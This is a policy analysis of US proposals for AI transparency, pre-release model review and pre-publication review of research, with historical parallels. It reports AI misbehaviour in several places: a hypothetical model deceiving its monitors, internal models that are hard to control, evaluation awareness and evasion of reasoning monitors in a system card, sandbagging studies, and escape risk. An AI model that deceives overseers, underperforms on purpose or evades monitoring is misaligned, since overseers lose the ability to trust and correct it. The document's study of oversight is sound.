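If reports are required only at release, a company that decides a model is too dangerous to sell never has to publish one, so the public would learn least about the models that most worry their developers. This gap has become more important. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released, and staff were debating whether to keep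 future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The remaining duties are incident reports and the quarterly summaries, both confidential. A lab that starts using a new model the day after filing a summary can wait three months before reporting it. The laws also require only a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and do not specify what an assessment must cover.

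The FRONTIER Act would go further for very large developers. The licensed outside body that assesses them would have to cover internal use and report at least every six months. It would also have to file a supplemental report within seven days if, for example, a model's emerging abilities meant that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer held. The outside body, rather than the lab, would decide when this capability trigger had been met.

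Charnock and colleagues try to specify what a useful report on internal models would say. They focus on models that do privileged tasks, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the lab's core systems, including models that customers can use too. Their list covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and they would give priority to four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours the lab monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
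- broadly how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models;
- what safety measures apply to the internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

A lab would publish a high-level summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. It would report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The paper acknowledges that "significant change" needs a better definition. It discusses the option of requiring an update whenever a change undermines the lab's published argument that its internal use is safe. A quarter without much change would then need only a short filing.

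This would tell officials much more than the current summaries do, but it could also change how labs behave. If a lab revealed that it had shifted a lot of computing to internal AI research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same, and a lab that must disclose weaknesses might look less hard for them. Charnock and colleagues think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could later be used to hold them to account. That seems too optimistic, because the record helps only if somebody eventually finds out what was happening. They acknowledge that reports are hard to verify without access to the models, and point to a recent exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models.

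### Notice before training

A duty to prenotify would apply earlier, requiring a lab to tell officials, perhaps 30 days ahead, that it planned a training run above a certain size. President Biden's 2023 order sought information about planned training, but no current state law requires it. Once a run has begun, California and New York law already takes into account how much computing the company intends to use. A prenotification rule could use the same measure but require notice before the run starts.

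But a lab might plan to stop at 0.8 × 10^26 operations and later decide to add 0.3 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning, in which case it would owe notice only when most of the training was over. A lower threshold for notices, such as 0.5 × 10^26, would cover this run but also produce more filings about models that never reach the frontier. Labs could also announce enormous runs just in case, so the rule would need to make them correct the figure if the actual total was very different.

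The notice would be useful mainly because officials would know when training was expected to end and when to ask for test results, even if the lab never released the model. Like a detailed registry entry, the notice would have to be confidential.

### What officials would learn about Alder's model

Suppose that in 2027 every law, bill and proposal described here applied to Alder. Alder has spent $4 billion on AI over three years, so it counts as large but not very large under the FRONTIER Act. It starts its run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 March and finishes on 27 May. On 12 July, tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in common software, and on 20 July engineers start using it in-house. On 14 September, the model deceives the staff who monitor it, and they notice the same day. Alder starts selling access on 1 November. It files its quarterly summaries on the last day of March,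 June, September and December.

The table shows when officials would first learn of each event.

| | Training starts, 1 March | Tests find the ability, 12 July | In-house use starts, 20 July | Model deceives staff, 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | No report | 30 September, if the summary mentions it; otherwise 1 November | 29 September, in the incident report | 29 September |
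| **New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act** | No report | 30 September, if the summary mentions it; otherwise 1 November | 17 September, in the incident report | 17 September |
| **House bill of June 2026** | No report | 19 July | No separate report | 21 September |
| **Charnock and colleagues' proposal** | No report | 20 July | 20 July | 18 October, or sooner if Alder considers it a significant change |
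| **30-day prenotification** | 30 January | No report | No report | No report |

Without the September incident, New York might not hear of the model until 30 September, 80 days after the tests and 72 days after engineers began using it. Software makers who relied on the public report would wait until 1 November, 112 days after the tests, and would get no report if Alder decided not to sell the model.

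The June bill would cut officials' wait to a week. But its reports would be confidential, so software makers would benefit only if the Commerce Department warned them. The bill would also work well with prenotification, because officials would learn from the January notice when to expect test results and receive them in the July report. Both documents would still be Alder's own account, and an official who doubted them would need access to the model to check.

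## How would a government review a model before release?

With access to the model, officials could check Alder's account themselves. The US government spent much of 2026 trying to arrange that kind of access. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made agreements to test labs' models. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order that asks developers for up to 30 days of early access, a surprising step for an administration that had mostly left AI companies alone. He had backed away from an earlier version. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes that version as partly a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company called too dangerous to release to the public.

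### From submission to result

Officials first have to decide which models to review. The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives that decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency. The agencies develop a classified set of hacking tests and a threshold, and a model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". This threshold is based on what a model can do, unlike the computing thresholds in the state laws, but it covers only hacking. Alder's flaw-finding model would probably qualify, but a poor hacker would not, even if it could talk a beginner through making a pathogen.

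The threshold is classified too, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Keeping it secret makes it harder for a lab to aim for a score just below it. A lab also can't be sure whether its model is covered without asking, so the order lets developers ask while a model is still in development.

Next, the lab gives testers access to the model. The order calls for "access" without specifying what kind, along with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against theft by insiders. The kind of access largely determines what testers can find out.

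| What testers get | What they can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **An ordinary account** | How the product behaves for customers, and whether its safeguards hold | Refusals can hide what the model is able to do |
| **A version with the safeguards off** | What the model can do when it cooperates | The lab has to guard a more dangerous version |
| **Permission to train a copy** | Abilities that appear only after further training | Needs more time, skill and computing |
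| **The weights** | All of this, plus what happens inside the model, without the lab watching | A thief could steal the model from the government |

To test a model's hacking ability, officials might put it in a copy of a company's network, give it ordinary hacking tools, and ask it to read a file on a protected server. They would run the test many times with different instructions and see how far the model got. Then they would try to trick the public version, with its safeguards on, into doing the same thing. Biology is harder to test because testers can't let a model help make a real pathogen, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as questions about laboratory steps that published methods leave out.

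The length of the review was one of the main disputes over the order. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A separate Senate bill, which would give the government access 45 days before release, has not become law. The signed order's 30 days come before a lab gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as power companies and security firms, so the public launch may be later. If Alder submitted its model on 2 October, partners could have it on 1 November. If they then had four weeks to repair their software, the public would get the model on 29 November.

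The order gives officials no power to stop any of this, but they can share their assessments with the lab and help choose the partners. The order also created a clearinghouse that checks the software flaws people find and coordinates the repairs.

### How voluntary was it?

Within weeks, officials went from giving advice to restricting who could use models. In mid-June, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had unveiled days earlier. Anthropic took both offline. On 26 June, it announced that a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it didn't want this to become the normal way to release models. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved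 customers*, called the vetting unprecedented.

A ban on foreign users is a blunt way to stop a release. To keep the models online, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, which may be why it withdrew them for everybody. The ban came after the models were out, so it was not a pre-release review, but it gave every other lab a good reason to cooperate with one.

In July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that officials had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the same report, a White House official said the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because a lab may need no formal approval and still think it unwise to launch before officials are satisfied. For the lab, this is close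 to needing a licence, but without published criteria, a deadline for a decision or an obvious way to appeal.

The framework that was supposed to set out the process did not clear this up. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details. Constantin noted that the framework is not classified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while smaller labs, and hospitals hoping to become trusted partners, had no public text to consult.

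On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with six AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

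The accord may improve safety inside the companies, but it isn't a system of pre-release review. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model in January and receive the audit in June.

### What officials could do with a bad result

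Suppose officials test Alder's model and conclude that criminals could use it to shut down hospitals. If the officials can only advise, they can tell Alder, warn the hospitals and hope that Alder waits. This may be enough when the lab is cautious or the repair is quick. An advisory review also gives a lab less reason to hide bad results than a binding one. But advice is less likely to work if Alder disagrees, or if a rival is about to launch something similar and Alder would lose its best customers by waiting.

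Several Senate negotiators wanted to go further. Their September draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A Senate aide and a lobbyist described this "duty of care" in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A company could have challenged a block in court.

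Under a duty of care, the developer has to show that it has taken reasonable care, so officials don't have to predict a particular disaster. They could ask Alder, for example, why it had not given hospitals time to repair their software, and block the release if it had no good answer. But it is hard to decide what counts as reasonable when the industry has few settled standards, and a court would have to judge technical evidence while the launch was on hold.

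The July version of the FRONTIER Act is narrower and would allow emergency orders against models that present an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The lab would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, so together the two orders could stop a model for 135 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding.

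The lab could contest an order at a fast hearing and then in federal court. The civil penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million a day, while Alder earns only about $5.5 million a day. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison, according to a summary of the bill by PolicyRisk.

The hard part would be showing that the risk was imminent. The bill defines an imminent risk as "present or impending", which fits a model that is breaking into hospital computer systems today. The definition fits less well when tests suggest a 5 percent chance that a model will escape its developer's control sometime next year. Most of the worrying test results are likely to be like this, with both the chance and the date of harm uncertain. A duty of care could deal with them more easily than an emergency power could.

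An emergency power also depends on someone noticing the emergency. Under the bill, licensed outside bodies would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, but Alder is too small to be required to have one. Its annual auditor would check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Otherwise, the Secretary would have to learn of a risk from Alder's reports, a tip-off or the news.

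### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed it and called its contents sensible policies that Congress should adopt. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess labs and their models periodically, and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

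Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. The events of June lend that argument some support. The government got two models taken offline without publicly showing that either was about to kill 50 people, a standard it would apparently have had to meet under the draft.

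The FRONTIER Act differs less than the criticism suggests. Its July version uses almost the same thresholds for deaths and damage, and also requires the risk to be imminent. It would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds. It lists more dangers, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

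Anthropic's draft would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This is a weakness, because an evaluator who wrote a harsh report would still be paid but might not get next year's contract. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their business to whichever agency was most generous. If the Commerce Department assigned the evaluators, labs could still pay them but could not choose the most lenient one.

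### Where Congress stands in December

The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Earlier that month, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to ask Senate leaders for binding standards, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or to the public (ARI, 2026).

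Stronger proposals followed. Three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft came out in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Representative Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills and finds that none would override stronger state laws, a major change from the July version of FRONTIER.

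| | Who examines the model | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June executive order** | Federal agencies | Advise, and help choose the first users | In force, voluntary |
| **Senate negotiators' draft** | The developer shows the Commerce Secretary that it is taking reasonable care | Block a model | Talks stalled in September |
| **FRONTIER Act, July version** | Private bodies with a federal licence, for very large developers | Suspend or restrict a model for 45 days, then 90 | In committee; Trahan has revised it |
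| **Anthropic's draft** | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Block a model that poses an imminent risk | Pitched to lawmakers |
| **MONITOR Act** | Private verification bodies | Refuse permission to release | Introduced on 3 December |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Government evaluators inside the lab | Set safety standards and block a release | Discussion draft |

MONITOR is a licensing scheme, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. A law could help labs as well as officials because it can include criteria and a right of appeal.

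They rate SAFE the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so a lab couldn't avoid review by keeping a model in-house. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in about five months.

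None of these proposals is likely to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January. SAFE is the only one of the three December bills with sponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version of FRONTIER, has not formally signed on to the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Any compulsory review would also have to satisfy the constitutional rules on prior restraint, and labs would object to the delay.

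### What a test can show

A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, such as break into a protected server. But if the model fails, testers know only that it failed under those conditions, with those tools and in that number of attempts.

Testing also leaves uncertainty about rare bad behaviour, which reviewers can calculate. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that testers see no misbehaviour in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. If they see none, they can be 95 percent confident that p is below roughly 3/n. After 3,000 clean tasks, the model could still misbehave about once in every 1,000. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, that could mean up to 1,000 incidents a day.

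To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need three million clean tasks. If each took an hour, they would have to run about 4,200 copies of the model day and night for 30 days. A large lab could do this, but a government office might not have enough computers, and it would also need an automatic way to check the results.

Thirty days is therefore probably long enough for automated hacking tests, which can run in parallel, but too short for anything that depends on people. Researchers testing whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work would have to recruit volunteers, train them in safety and wait for cells to grow. Testers also need time to learn how to get the best out of a new model, and users, who far outnumber testers, keep discovering abilities long after a release. The order's narrow focus on hacking suits its short window, but a wider review would need more time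 or would have to start before the model was finished.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use, an assumption that is becoming harder to believe. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a published account of the model's tests and risks, reported more signs that the model recognised when testers were evaluating it. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a million clean results may be poor evidence of how it will behave for customers.

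There is some evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves, though recognition alone doesn't prove that the model would act differently outside one. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Outside reviewers could repeat this kind of experiment only with the model's weights or a lot of help from the lab, which is a strong argument for giving them more access than an ordinary user account provides.

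A model might also do badly on purpose to seem less capable than it is. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. This is encouraging, but testers need permission to train a copy of the model and some good examples to train it on. They may not have any such examples if the model is better than they are at the task.

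Records of real work would help with both problems. An official might learn more from the logs of Alder's in-house use since July, which would cover the September deception, than from spending October running new tests. Officials would need a wider right to see documents, but the review would not have to be longer.

### Changes after approval

Customers may soon be using a different version of a model from the one officials reviewed. Suppose a lab's model passes review in October. The lab lets it browse the internet in November and trains it further with reinforcement learning in December. In January, the lab loosens a filter because customers complain that the model refuses harmless requests. Only the December change alters the weights, but any of the three could make the model more dangerous.

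Officials could record a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested, a short code that changes if any weight does. This would catch the December change but miss the other two. It would also flag every trivial update, and a lab that fixes small problems each week can't wait 30 days for each fix.

The law therefore has to specify which changes need a new review. The July version of FRONTIER would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification". A useful rule would cover new tools, weaker safeguards and much longer running times, as well as further training. The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can get a plan for future changes approved in advance and make those changes without a new application. Alder could similarly agree in October to rerun the hacking tests after any further training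 and to stop if the score rose by more than a set amount.

This works only if the lab can still change or withdraw the model.

### Open-weight models

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, filters on the lab's servers don't apply to copies running elsewhere, and the lab can't recall those copies if testers discover a new danger a month later.

Some people think reviewing an open-weight model is pointless. Officials would be approving safeguards that a user could remove the next day, and they could not foresee what people would build with the weights over the following years. And if a foreign lab has already published an equally capable model, stopping an American release would achieve little.

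The first objection is right about safeguards, so reviewers should assume that users will remove them and test what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe training the larger model to be as good as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI was already selling and had rated below its "high" risk level. It was at most slightly better at biology than other models that people could already download.

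That experiment is a good template for official reviewers, but the lab ran it on its own product, so a government would want to repeat it or watch. It also measured the worst that skilled people could do with 2025 methods. Someone with the same weights and better methods in 2027 might do more, so officials should leave a wide margin between the test result and the level they consider unacceptable.

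Pre-release review matters more for an open model than for a hosted one, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The review is officials' only chance to act on a problem, whereas they could still restrict a hosted model after release. A few weeks' notice also helps hospitals and power companies more when the model is open, since attackers will have it permanently.

Emergency orders are a poor tool for open-weight releases. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary could order Alder to stop distributing a model, but could not order the thousands of people who had already downloaded it to delete their copies. An order would have to come before publication, but the Secretary might not learn of the release until the morning it happened. A notice period that applied only to open-weight releases would give the Secretary time to act without delaying hosted models.

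The comparison with models already available is the best objection, and it should affect the result of a review. If Alder's model, after hostile training, is no more dangerous than one anybody can download, officials gain little by holding it back. They have much more reason to stop a model that is clearly ahead of those already available, but they have to test a model to find out which kind it is.

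## Could research papers be reviewed before publication?

Some people who want governments to review AI models want them to review research papers too, because officials who reviewed only models would miss new training methods. A better training method, once published, can improve every developer's next model, while publishing a model's weights gives the public only that model. When Alder describes its training method in its December paper, a rival can start using the method without access to Alder's model.

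Better methods also weaken the computing thresholds in registration laws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a lab could match a 10^26-operation model a year later with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, too few for the state laws to cover. Some single ideas have brought larger gains, such as the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and most language models now use. By the same estimate, it cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

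Paper review can rest on three kinds of authority. Under voluntary restraint, researchers and editors agree to hold papers back, but anyone who disagrees can still publish. A funder can make review a condition of a grant, so a researcher who refuses may lose the money but breaks no law. Classification makes it a crime to disclose certain information until officials release it. Physicists, cryptographers and flu researchers have between them worked under all three.

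### Fission papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, began asking colleagues to keep fission research secret in early 1939 because he feared that Nazi Germany would use it to build a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the plan he drew up with friends. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but editors would delay printing and only cooperating laboratories would see the manuscripts. Leading American and British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, partly because they doubted that everyone else would keep to such an unusual pact. In April they published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Germany wrote to their government about it.

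A second attempt, in 1940, worked. In February, Szilard (1940) asked the editor of the *Physical Review* not to print a paper he had submitted until he sent a telegram releasing it. That spring Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the National Research Council to set up a committee on publications. When editors were unsure whether to print a paper on fission, they sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to five other scientists and told the editors what the group had decided, though the group had no legal power.

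The US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, called the arrangement very successful, though most physicists soon joined the war effort and had little left to submit. Breit had told journal editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. In 1946, the *Physical Review*'s editor sent 18 withheld letters and articles for publication, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two reported the discovery of plutonium, and two of their authors shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

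Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory that same year. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material and on using it for power, except data that a new Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to publish. Such information is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the rule covers university researchers too.

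The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 anyway, with help from spies. Mark and Scher suggest that the secrecy may have succeeded indirectly, since there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist or other private group having a nuclear weapon. The scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium probably explains more of that than the secrecy does.

### Cryptography papers

In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong methods of encryption, which worried the NSA because its work depended on reading other countries' messages. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government could already forbid patent applicants from publishing their inventions or even using them. In 1978, it served such an order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, then withdrew it after protests.

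The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, looked for a compromise with the universities. The American Council on Education, which represents them, convened a study group, and in 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold a paper, but they could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many cryptographers submitted papers, and the NSA seems to have let most of them through unchanged.

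Ralph Merkle of Xerox designed two new ciphers, and the company sent his paper on them to the NSA before publication. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish the paper, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the next year.

The request had no legal force, but a company that sells to the government has reasons to comply. Even so, a single reader who disagreed was able to defeat it. The public probably benefited when attempts to keep cryptography secret failed, because published cryptography now protects online banking and shopping, and years of attacks by outside experts are the main reason to trust it.

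### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health funded both. After the teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them. In December, the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

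The board could only advise. While the journals held the papers, officials tried but failed to find a workable way to give the full versions to people with a good reason to see them, such as health agencies watching for the same mutations in wild birds. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The board read revised manuscripts in March and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, so one part of the process was compulsory.

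The review delayed publication by about half a year, and the details appeared in the end. By the time the board gave its advice, the experiments were over and Fouchier had already described the results at a conference in September 2011.

The US government responded by moving review earlier and making it a condition of funding. Under a March 2012 policy, agencies had to check the projects they funded against a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. They would then agree with the researchers on how to reduce the risks, including how to communicate the results. If that wasn't enough, an agency could ask for redactions, classify the work or stop funding it. A similar condition in AI would cover universities with federal grants but miss most frontier research, which companies fund themselves.

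### What AI labs already withhold

AI researchers argued about openness in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI published a paper about it but at first released only the smallest version of the model, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had published a copy of similar size, which they built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Because OpenAI had published the idea behind the model, withholding the model itself delayed access only until someone else built one from the paper.

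The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, then tried to develop norms for the whole field. It suggested that researchers could delay publication until defences were ready, set a release date in advance, or hold a paper until another group was close to publishing something similar. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw warns the software's maker before telling the public. The Partnership recognised that AI could not simply copy this practice, because when a paper shows how to make realistic fake video, for example, there is no obvious maker to warn.

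Commercial secrecy has since had a much larger effect than these norms. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind, which had a long tradition of open research, later imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and made researchers get several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times investigation. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers altogether. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

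Large labs have therefore already built systems to review papers, but their purpose is to protect the company. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports claims that DeepMind held back papers showing weaker performance by Google's models, and papers on weaknesses in OpenAI's. The public has a strong interest in seeing such papers. The Partnership on AI had warned that a company might present protecting its intellectual property as social responsibility.

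### Proposals for compulsory review

Mark and Scher outline a classification scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would let certain agencies classify sensitive AI research, including work done outside government, and researchers could publish their findings once officials declassified them. No agency has this power now. Mark and Scher expect the scheme to face serious First Amendment objections.

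*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers paper review as one of 28 ways to check whether labs are obeying a ban on some kinds of research. Labs and researchers in sensitive fields would register their plans and submit their results before publication, and software could do much of the sorting. Registering plans would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make violations harder to excuse, because a lab that did forbidden work would have either avoided registering it or been approved by mistake. Many computer scientists share code publicly as they write it, so pre-publication review would also require them to keep their working files private.

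Any such law has to say which research it covers, and the 2025 draft treaty gives one of the more detailed definitions. It would restrict research on general training methods that significantly raise a model's abilities or dramatically cut the computing power needed, on methods for training outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips. Work on a specific use, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted unless it advanced general abilities. An official body would sort the restricted work into research that governments monitor and research that nobody may do, fund, teach or publish.

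That last category goes far beyond paper review. If officials only stop Alder from publishing a method, Alder can still use it, and its next model will arrive just as soon. Paper review slows the spread of a method to other developers, but slowing the leading lab requires limits on research or training. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments wanting to restrain AI progress for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

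### Can reviewers recognise a dangerous paper?

Breit's reviewers knew their field unusually well, and most of them knew which measurements mattered for a bomb. But physicists could still miss the significance of their own work. In June 1940, before Breit's system was fully working, the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on making neptunium, the first step toward plutonium. According to Weart, they had failed to connect their work with fission. Louis Turner of Princeton had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it, in a paper that Szilard persuaded him to hold back.

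AI papers are probably harder to judge. The transformer paper was mainly about translating between languages, and a reviewer in 2017 would have needed remarkable foresight to stop it. Small experiments are also a poor guide to large ones. Scher notes that many ideas look good in small tests but disappoint at scale, and that the benefits of several of the most important ideas depend on scale. A university team may not know whether its method matters, and a reviewer who has only the paper can't know either.

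Screening for rare dangers also produces many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 papers are dangerous, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest. They would flag 9 dangerous papers and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged papers would be dangerous. Officials could examine the flagged papers more closely, but withholding them all would do a lot of damage to ordinary science.

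A large lab can find out how well a method works at scale by trying it in a big training run before writing about it. A narrow rule could require review only when the authors' own tests show, for example, that a method halves the computing needed in runs above 10^24 operations. Reviewers would have a measured result to judge, and nearly all university papers would be exempt. But a lab eager to publish could avoid review by skipping the test or running it just below the limit.

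### Would withholding a paper delay anyone?

Even if reviewers pick out the right paper, withholding it delays only those who would not soon have found the method themselves, and several people often have the same good idea at about the same time. Joliot's team and the group around Fermi and Szilard discovered independently, in the same month, that fission releases neutrons. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out a method of public-key encryption in 1973. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who knew nothing of his secret work, found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it.

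The gap can be shorter in AI. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and gave few details about its training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its method. DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that such a model was possible. Equipment is not much of a barrier to this sort of work. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips.

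Secrecy can also leave visible gaps. During the war, TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research to print. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

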